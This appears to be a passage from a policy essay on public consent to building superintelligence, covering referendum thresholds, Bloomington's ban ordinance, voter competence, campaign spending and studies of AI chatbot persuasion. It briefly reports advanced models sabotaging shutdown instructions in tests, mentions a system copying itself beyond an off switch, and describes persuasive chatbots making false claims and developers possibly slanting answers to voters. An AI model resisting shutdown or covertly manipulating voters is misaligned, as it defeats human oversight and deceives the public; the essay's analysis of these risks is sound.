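To see how much the rule matters, suppose a country with 1,000,000 registered voters holds a referendum on lifting its ban. Turnout is 60%, and 65% of those who vote say yes. That makes 390,000 yes votes, 210,000 no votes, and 400,000 registered voters who didn't vote.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority of votes | 300,001 | Passes |
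| A majority of votes, and an approval quorum of 25% of registered voters | 300,001 | Passes |
| Three-fifths of votes | 360,000 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes | 400,000 | Fails |
| A majority of votes, and 40% of registered voters | 400,000 | Fails |
| 95% of registered voters | 950,000 | Fails |

The 25% quorum is like Taiwan's. It makes no difference here, because turnout was high enough for any majority to clear it.

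The 40% rule comes from Scotland. In 1978 the British Parliament passed an act to set up a Scottish assembly, subject to a referendum. George Cunningham, a Labour MP who disliked the plan, won an amendment that required the government to propose repealing the act if fewer than 40% of the electorate voted yes. On 1 March 1979 about 52% of those who voted said yes, but turnout was about 64%, so yes voters made up only 33% of the electorate. Parliament repealed the act that summer.

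Many Scots felt cheated because their side had won more votes and still lost. The rule in effect counted everyone who didn't vote as a no, including people who didn't care and people who had died since officials compiled the register. In 1997 Scots voted again, without a 40% rule, and 74% said yes on a turnout of 60%. That was about 45% of the electorate, enough to pass under Cunningham's rule too, which made the result hard to dispute. Support had taken 18 years to reach that level.

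The main theoretical argument for a simple majority comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. He proved in 1952 that, when there are two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result and also does three things:

1. It treats all voters alike.
2. It treats both options alike.
3. It breaks a tie when one voter changes sides, and never counts extra support for an option against it.

A supermajority requirement fails the second test because it favours the status quo. That is a fault for most decisions, but it may be justified here because mistakenly approving superintelligence could be irreversible. The same reasoning suggests that a simple majority should be enough to impose a ban.

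But a threshold can also be too high. In the 2025 survey, 30% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed. If they all voted against it, however safe it was, any threshold above 70% would give them a veto, even if everyone else supported it. A sensible threshold for "strong" support is therefore probably between 60% and 70% of votes, with a quorum so that a small turnout can't decide the matter. This range is a judgement, and someone who thought the decision was irreversible could reasonably set the threshold higher.

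### Bloomington's 95% rule

The most extreme threshold anyone has proposed comes from Bloomington, a university city in Indiana. Council member Dave Rollo first raised the subject in 2023 with a resolution calling for a moratorium on general AI. He withdrew it after an hour of deliberation, once Indiana University had given its view, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. In June 2026 the council adopted a resolution on AI's existential risks, which cites the Statement on Superintelligence in its footnotes.

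Rollo followed this with a local law that would ban distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits. As first proposed, it could be repealed only if 95% of the city's registered voters approved.

No ordinary election would meet that test. Because not voting counts against repeal, the ban would stay even if 94% of registered voters turned out and all of them voted to end it. On paper, this consent condition is therefore a permanent ban. In practice, a later council could probably repeal the rule itself by an ordinary vote, for the same reason that Parliament and Congress can't bind their successors.

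The council amended the ordinance before voting on it. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that some of the changes narrowed its scope and addressed concerns that it would affect ordinary AI users. Published accounts don't make clear whether the 95% rule survived. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes the final version as a temporary measure to make up for the lack of state and federal laws, a description that would not fit well with a ban that only 95% of voters could lift.

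On 4 November the council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 0, with two members absent. The city could impose civil penalties on violators or refer them to the county prosecutor. The ordinance's prohibition didn't mention development, so it was narrower than the Statement in that respect.

Fifteen days later the mayor, Kerry Thomson, said she wouldn't sign it. In her statement, printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she took the risks seriously but asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcing the ban might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. She also worried about discouraging researchers and entrepreneurs. The night before her announcement, Rollo had told the council that the ban was "emphatically not" aimed at the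 AI that local businesses and the university use.

In Indiana, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor does nothing for ten days. The council could still override the veto with six of its nine votes. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, so an override could pass even if one of them switched sides. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*, about an earlier veto, explains that state law allows an override only at the first meeting after the mayor's deadline. That meeting was due on 2 December, and published reports don't yet make clear what the council did. Rollo told Askins he was still optimistic about finding a version the mayor would sign.

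Bloomington's residents never voted on the ordinance. It took only seven council members to pass it and the mayor to stop it, but the original draft would have required almost the whole electorate to agree to undo it.

### Asking more than once

A fixed schedule of votes would keep a ban from becoming permanent just because no one revisited it. But it would also give those who want to build superintelligence repeated chances to win approval, and they might need to win only one vote.

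Suppose most people are mildly against superintelligence, and the yes side has a one in four chance of winning any vote, perhaps because of a medical breakthrough or a low turnout. If the country votes every year for ten years and the results are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 94%. If it requires two yes votes in a row, the chance falls to 39%, and if it requires three, to about 10%. These figures exaggerate the danger, because real results are not independent: people who voted no last year will mostly vote no again. But repeated votes still create an imbalance, because a yes might be permanent while a no lasts only until the next year's vote.

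Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty in June 2001. The government asked them again in October 2002, when 63% said yes, and it didn't hold a third vote. Turnout rose from 35% to 49%, so the second result was better evidence of what the Irish wanted. But a government that repeats a vote only after losing accepts a yes as final without giving a no the same weight.

Some laws limit how often a question can be put to a vote. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, at least seven years must pass between votes on whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland. For superintelligence, a gap of several years would give people time to learn from weaker systems and would prevent campaigners from wearing voters down. But it would also make a mistaken refusal more harmful, since patients whom superintelligence might have helped would have to wait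 for the next vote.

Medicine has a more exact model for decisions that are hard to reverse. When Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a sterilisation, the patient must normally sign the consent form between 30 and 180 days before the operation. The minimum protects people from a decision made in a bad week, and the maximum prevents surgeons from relying on consent given years earlier.

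Both limits would suit a vote to lift a ban. The Swedish and Finnish rule of two votes with an election in between would provide the delay, and the permission could lapse if nobody used it within a few years. The lapse matters because the technology changes quickly. Voters who approved a superintelligence in 2030 might have had in mind a different machine from the one a company was ready to train in 2036.

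### Taking consent back

Until a superintelligence exists, a country can withdraw its consent fairly easily by cancelling a licence or stopping a training run, and the main cost is the money already spent. Sweden reversed its nuclear power policy more than once in this way.

After a superintelligence is built, the public could withdraw its consent in practice only if somebody could switch the system off, the people who control it were willing to obey a public vote, and the country could manage without it.

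In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, the highest support for anything it tested. The question didn't say how the switch would work. The institute describes three kinds of control that might provide one: restricting the chips that run the system, revoking access to the model, and cutting off the power or network at the data centre. All three would work only if the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere and nobody has stolen it. The institute also notes that some advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests.

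Even if the off switch works perfectly, a company that controls it could ignore a public vote to turn the system off. A law could give the switch to a public body and require it to act on a referendum, but by the time of a vote, the owners of a superintelligence might have enough power to get the law changed.

Dependence could be just as serious. A superintelligence might have run a country's power grid, hospitals and food distribution for ten years by the time 60% of voters want it gone. The engineers who once did the work might have retired, with nobody trained to replace them. Britain took more than three and a half years to leave the European Union after its 2016 referendum, even though its own civil servants had kept the government running throughout its membership and the EU could not stop it from leaving. Switching off a system that did most of a country's thinking could take far longer.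 Some voters would sensibly choose to keep a superintelligence they wished nobody had built, so their votes would show acquiescence rather than consent.

A licence that expired unless voters renewed it would make the owners keep persuading the public, but only while the country could still switch the system off and live without it. A government that can't promise to preserve that option should say so on the first ballot paper, because people who think they are approving a trial haven't consented to something permanent.

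## Whether the public is competent to judge

Even if a government words its ballot paper honestly and chooses a sensible threshold, it may still be asking people who know very little about AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34% of the American participants knew beforehand that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents something false as fact. Fewer than 20% knew what kind of data companies use to train language models. These people had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most.

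Figures like these support the technocratic objection, which is that experts, not the public, should decide questions that need specialist knowledge.

### From Lippmann to Brennan

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that democratic theory relied on a citizen who could form a sound view on every public question. He said he had never met one. People are busy, and they know most events only through the news. Lippmann wanted insiders with specialist knowledge to run public affairs, and the public to step in only to back one set of insiders against another.

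The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it makes sense for a voter to stay ignorant. Someone who spends a month studying AI before a referendum with 20 million voters will almost certainly get the same result as if they hadn't. A person choosing a car has a better reason to do research, because they will get the car they choose.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant could fairly complain that the jurors had used their power over him incompetently. Brennan thinks people have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate. Applied to superintelligence, his argument goes like this:

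1. Nobody should have to bear a grave risk because other people made a decision incompetently.
2. Most voters don't know enough about AI to judge the risk from superintelligence, and they have little reason to learn.
3. Their vote would impose that risk on people who voted the other way and on people who had no vote.
4. So the decision should go to people who are competent to make it.

The argument from imposed risk can also be used against the people who usually make it. If a company may not risk everyone's lives, it is hard to see why an ignorant majority should be allowed to.

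The second premise is weaker than it looks, because whether it holds depends on what voters have to judge. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, scientists would already have agreed that superintelligence could be built safely, so voters wouldn't have to judge that. A lorry driver can decide whether she wants to live in a country that no longer needs drivers without knowing how a company trains a model.

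The conclusion also assumes that someone competent is available. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Some 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. National legislators have more staff to advise them, but if ignorance disqualifies voters, it may also disqualify many elected officials.

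Even real experts would need more than knowledge to have the right to decide, because the argument from legitimacy applies to them as much as to the companies. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

### Where the shoe pinches

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He argued that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. On this view, experts who don't hear from the people affected may solve the wrong problem.

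After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the government stopped sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, from selling contaminated sheep and said the restrictions would last about three weeks. Scientists had expected the soil to lock up the radioactive caesium, as clay does, but the hills were peaty and the grass kept absorbing it. The last restrictions ended in 2012. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew that those fields couldn't feed so many animals for so long. Although the farmers couldn't have corrected the scientists' mistake about the soil, they could have told officials that the grazing advice wouldn't work.

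Dewey's reply works for harms that people have already felt. Translators and illustrators can describe what AI has done to their work, and experts should listen to them. But nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so the public has no experience yet of what losing control of one would be like.

### Many heads

Landemore makes the bolder claim in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can reach better decisions than a few experts. She draws on a computer simulation by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers searched a circle of numbers for the highest one, each using a different search rule. Groups picked at random did better on average than groups of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers worked in similar ways and got stuck in the same places.

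In the simulation, every searcher could see at once whether a new number was higher. But people arguing about whether a superintelligence would stay under control have no such check until somebody builds it. A varied group is therefore more likely to help by noticing a danger that engineers have overlooked than by estimating its probability.

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on how well the public makes estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by 2025, the pooled forecasts were more accurate than a typical participant's by roughly one standard deviation. But a separate group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard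 deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the third. The benefit of pooling skilled forecasters' estimates is therefore no reason to replace those forecasters with the public.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the best-known argument for trusting large groups. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows.

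| Voters | Chance that the majority is right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | The same chance, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 551 will be right on average. The standard deviation is √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16 voters. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer voters are right, which is more than three standard deviations below the average and happens less than once in a thousand such votes.

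Nobody knows whether a typical voter would be more or less than 50% likely to judge correctly about superintelligence. If the chance is below 50%, then by the same reasoning that makes large electorates reliable under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The other difficulty is that voters' judgments are not independent, because they watch the same programmes and read the same headlines. Suppose news coverage is sound three times out of four and misleading the fourth, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right when it is sound and a 40% chance when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 55% of the time (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%). A majority of 1,001 voters will almost certainly be right when the coverage is sound and almost certainly wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time. That is better than one voter alone,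 but increasing the number of voters to a hundred million would not improve it.

Experts share errors too, since they read the same papers and often trained in the same departments. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

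### What people do with a briefing

If ignorance is the problem, pollsters can inform people before asking their views. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried this with 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents came from online panels they had chosen to join. They read a briefing on AI and rated arguments for and against each proposal before giving their own view. Experts on each side had reviewed the material, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

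The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey on a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing, so at least half found an argument on each side convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

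People may have understood the drawbacks of testing and still wanted it, or many may have agreed with whatever they had just read. Support rose with education, from 75% among people who had not gone beyond high school to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees, which makes it harder to blame the result on ignorance. But the researchers didn't ask for people's views before the briefing, so nobody can tell whether it changed any minds. They also didn't ask about superintelligence, although the briefing mentioned the fear of AI that humans can't control.

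In a deliberative poll, researchers measure change by surveying a sample of the public, letting its members discuss balanced material and question experts, and then surveying them again. A control group answers the surveys without taking part in the discussions. Meta's chatbot forum used this method, with 1,108 people in the control groups. By the end of the weekend, the share of American participants who understood hallucination had risen from 34% to 50%, and the share who knew about training data had risen from 19.5% to 24.4%. German participants learned more, and 60% understood hallucination afterwards. A technocrat could fairly point out that about three-quarters of the American participants still didn't know what language models learn from.

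But people can set sensible conditions without that knowledge. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. They were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

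Organisers have used these exercises for more immediate questions than superintelligence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. Online events may also work less well than meetings in person. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* treats this as an open question, and its evidence that moderated discussion reduces polarisation comes from face-to-face events.

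Deliberation also creates shared information, since everyone hears the same speakers. After the weekend with Meta, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 audience members at a public event at Harvard raised their average estimate of existential risk from 50.5% to 56.9%. Both groups may have learned something true, but if the speakers had been wrong, a larger audience would not have corrected the error.

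### Experts estimate, the public decides

A third reply to the technocratic objection is that experts should estimate the risk from superintelligence, and the public should decide how much risk to accept and for what gain. Similarly, an engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will burst in the next hundred years, but whether the people in the valley should accept that chance in return for cheap electricity isn't an engineering question.

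Evidence suggests that the second task needs the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, who rated possible developments in AI from a list of 71. The experts expected less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. Better information might correct a mistaken estimate of risk, but training in computer science doesn't teach anyone how to weigh lost jobs against a new medicine. If experts decided alone, they would impose their own weights on everyone else.

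Some of the difference is about facts, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, initially of 339 experts, that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The institute compares the experts' answers with the public's. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public also expected slower progress. Its median forecast was that AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic passed that mark in May, before the survey closed. Voters who think superintelligence is further off than it is might not take the question seriously enough.

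The division of labour also requires experts to give a numerical estimate of the risk, not just a verdict. A scientist who calls a system "safe" has already decided that the remaining risk is small enough, which is the decision the public was supposed to make.

### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree about the risk of human extinction. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% and 0.38%. AI researchers disagree as much among themselves. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

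How much the disagreement matters depends on what the public would accept. Suppose, for simplicity, that 3% and 0.38% were estimates of the risk from one proposed superintelligence:

| Highest risk the public would accept | Decision if the specialists are right (3%) | Decision if the superforecasters are right (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Don't build | Don't build |
| 1% | Don't build | Build |
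| 5% | Build | Build |

In the top and bottom rows, the public can decide without knowing which group is right. In the middle row, whoever chooses between the estimates makes the decision. Averaging them wouldn't avoid this, since somebody would have to choose the average and whose estimates went into it.

Past accuracy is little help in deciding whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast short-term questions and how high they estimated the long-term risks to be.

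The public could instead decide in advance what to do about disagreement. It might decide that nobody may build until nearly all qualified experts put the risk below 0.1%. The Statement's first condition does roughly this. The division of labour therefore works under the Statement, provided that the scientific consensus is that the risk is below a level the public accepts. It fails if a government that fears losing a race to China holds the vote while experts still disagree. Voters would then have to decide which experts to believe, the task Lippmann and Brennan think they are least fit for.

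### Whom the experts work for

Dewey also warned that a class of experts would grow remote from everyone else and acquire interests of its own. Many AI specialists work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. About 71% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Senior staff often own shares that would be worth far more if their employer succeeded.

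Suppose 1,000 specialists vote on whether a superintelligence would be safe, and 700 of them work for developers. If 90% of those 700 vote yes but only 40% of the other 300 do, 750 vote yes in total. A company could announce that three-quarters of the world's specialists thought the system safe, although most of the independent ones thought it unsafe.

Employment doesn't determine what people think. The AI company employees who called for an international slowdown did so against their apparent financial interest. Independent critics can have interests too, since a group that campaigns against a danger may lose its funding if the danger goes away. But employees have access to the systems, an advantage that independent critics lack. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that the leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers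 report.

The US Food and Drug Administration normally keeps outside advisers from voting on a drug if they own shares in the company that makes it, though it can grant waivers. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the people who know the most. It would be better to let them give evidence but not vote, and to give independent specialists the same access to the systems. Developers also pay for some of the exercises that inform the public. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. An exercise meant to prepare voters for a decision on superintelligence would need other funding.

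Americans seem to want oversight of AI but be unsure who should provide it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults for RAND, an American research organisation, in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues read as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people trusted nobody on the list, which didn't include independent scientists or a public vote.

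More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. This is surprising because 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

Independent experts do well when a survey includes them among the options. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) puts trust in them to govern AI at 56%, against 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. A panel of independent experts would therefore start with more public trust than an ordinary government agency, as long as enough experts stayed out of the industry to fill it.

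## Support manufactured by campaigns and AI persuasion

If nobody may build superintelligence without public support, every company that wants to build it, and every government that wants it built, has a reason to produce that support. Ten more percentage points of support could be worth a lot of money to companies, so they would surely spend money to get them.

Kokotajlo recalls, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that before the Statement existed his colleagues at OpenAI talked about the need to "sell the public on AGI". He doesn't make clear whether that would have meant honest explanation, deception or something in between.

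### Which methods spoil consent

Suppose a couple are thinking of buying a house. The owner might try to win them over in several ways:

- **Argument.** She shows them a survey and explains why she thinks the price is fair.
- **One-sided advertising.** She praises the garden and never mentions the flight path overhead.
- **Hidden sponsorship.** A friendly neighbour tells them the street is quiet, and she is secretly paying him to say so.
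- **Deception.** She tells them the roof is new when it is 40 years old.

Deception invalidates the couple's consent, because they agreed to buy a house with a new roof and this house doesn't have one. Hidden sponsorship usually invalidates it too, even if the street is quiet, because they trusted the neighbour more than they would have trusted the owner. Both are manipulation, which the standard of free, prior and informed consent rules out. Argument doesn't invalidate consent, since people who disagree have no better way to change each other's minds.

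One-sided advertising is harder to judge. Buyers expect an owner to praise her house, and they can ask someone else about planes flying overhead. Her praise undermines their consent only if they can't hear from anyone else, perhaps because she has hired every surveyor in town. A vote on superintelligence could therefore be fair even if both sides ran slanted adverts, provided that each side could reach the same voters.

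### Money in the 2026 midterms

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million.

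| Network | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts; mostly won in safe seats |
| Public First (stricter rules) | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
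| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (stricter rules) | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

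The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, with $4.8 million for the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026) reports these figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and adds that Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

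The results leave open the possibility that money can buy support. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans who might have lost anyway. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited corruption and the cost of living.

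The AI industry may have spent much of its money to impress politicians more than voters. According to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on one candidate and $511,025 on another in the Texas primaries, although neither race was close. The cryptocurrency industry uses the same tactic. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that backing certain winners inflates a lobby's success rate, and that much of the lobby's influence comes from legislators' fear of it. Hashim expects legislators to fear the AI industry less after November. If a legislature had to approve superintelligence, a yes vote from a member who feared a super PAC would be poor evidence of what constituents wanted.

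Companies could spend money to sway a referendum on superintelligence. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Their opponents had roughly a tenth as much, and about 59% of voters said yes. Nobody can tell how many would have done so if the two sides had spent equally, which makes it hard to treat the result as consent.

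Some of the spending was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Voters may also know who paid for an advert without knowing why. In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and its adverts didn't mention crypto.

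Democratic candidates ran their own adverts about AI. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against big technology companies, counts more than 130 races with adverts on AI or the industry's accountability, and cites estimates that the adverts cost $60 million. Campaigns test such messages on voters before paying to broadcast them, so the adverts probably reflected public opinion more than they created it.

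### Testing the campaigners for a ban

Groups that want to ban superintelligence also need public support, and the same tests apply to them. The Future of Life Institute puts its name on its polls and open letters, and it has disclosed that its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Statement's preamble is ordinary one-sided advocacy. It begins by granting that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", but it mostly lists dangers.

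Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, wrote that the institute's poll showed "64% agreement on this, versus 5% supporting the status quo". But the 64% includes everyone who only wanted proof of safety first, so presenting it as support for the whole Statement misleads people, even if unintentionally.

ControlAI says openly that it drafted the British bill. Critics accuse groups like it of researching which messages will turn people against AI, but candidates and companies research their messages too. Such research seems harmless as long as the messages are true, which would rule out an advert that treated human extinction as certain or a company's advert that promised a cure for cancer.

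### What chatbots can do

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising typically shifts people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. The article covers two studies published in December 2025 that found conversations with AI can have larger effects.

In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The effect was more than 10 points when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Few people have a settled view of superintelligence,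 so opinion on it is probably more like opinion on that measure than opinion on Trump.

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was larger and appeared in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

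Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Training for persuasion helped more, at least for small models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger model from OpenAI.

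Accuracy often fell. The researchers had 466,769 claims checked and found 81% of them accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share dropped from 78% to 62% when they told it to use information. They estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the model made only slightly more false claims.

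A company could therefore deceive voters unintentionally, just by telling its chatbot to be convincing. The most persuasive versions made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and hardly anyone would check them all.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In Lin's study, about a third remained.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

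| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various human groups.

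AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

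### From an experiment to a campaign

Most of these people were in paid online studies, whereas voters at home can close the chat window and also hear from the other side. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not apply to real politics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 British study found conversation at least 41% more persuasive than a written message. Because its sample was huge, it is probably the better guide to what happens once people are talking to an AI, though it is little help in estimating how many would start.

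The number of people a chatbot reaches matters at least as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a conversation with one raises a voter's agreement by 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. If 2% of voters have the conversation, average agreement across the electorate rises by only 0.08 points. If half do, it rises by 2 points, which could decide a close referendum.

An ordinary campaign would struggle to reach that many people, but AI developers wouldn't, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. In a vote on superintelligence, the companies asking for permission would also control the assistants that many voters used to learn about the issue. A slight slant in millions of answers could influence voters more than any advert, and would be harder to notice.

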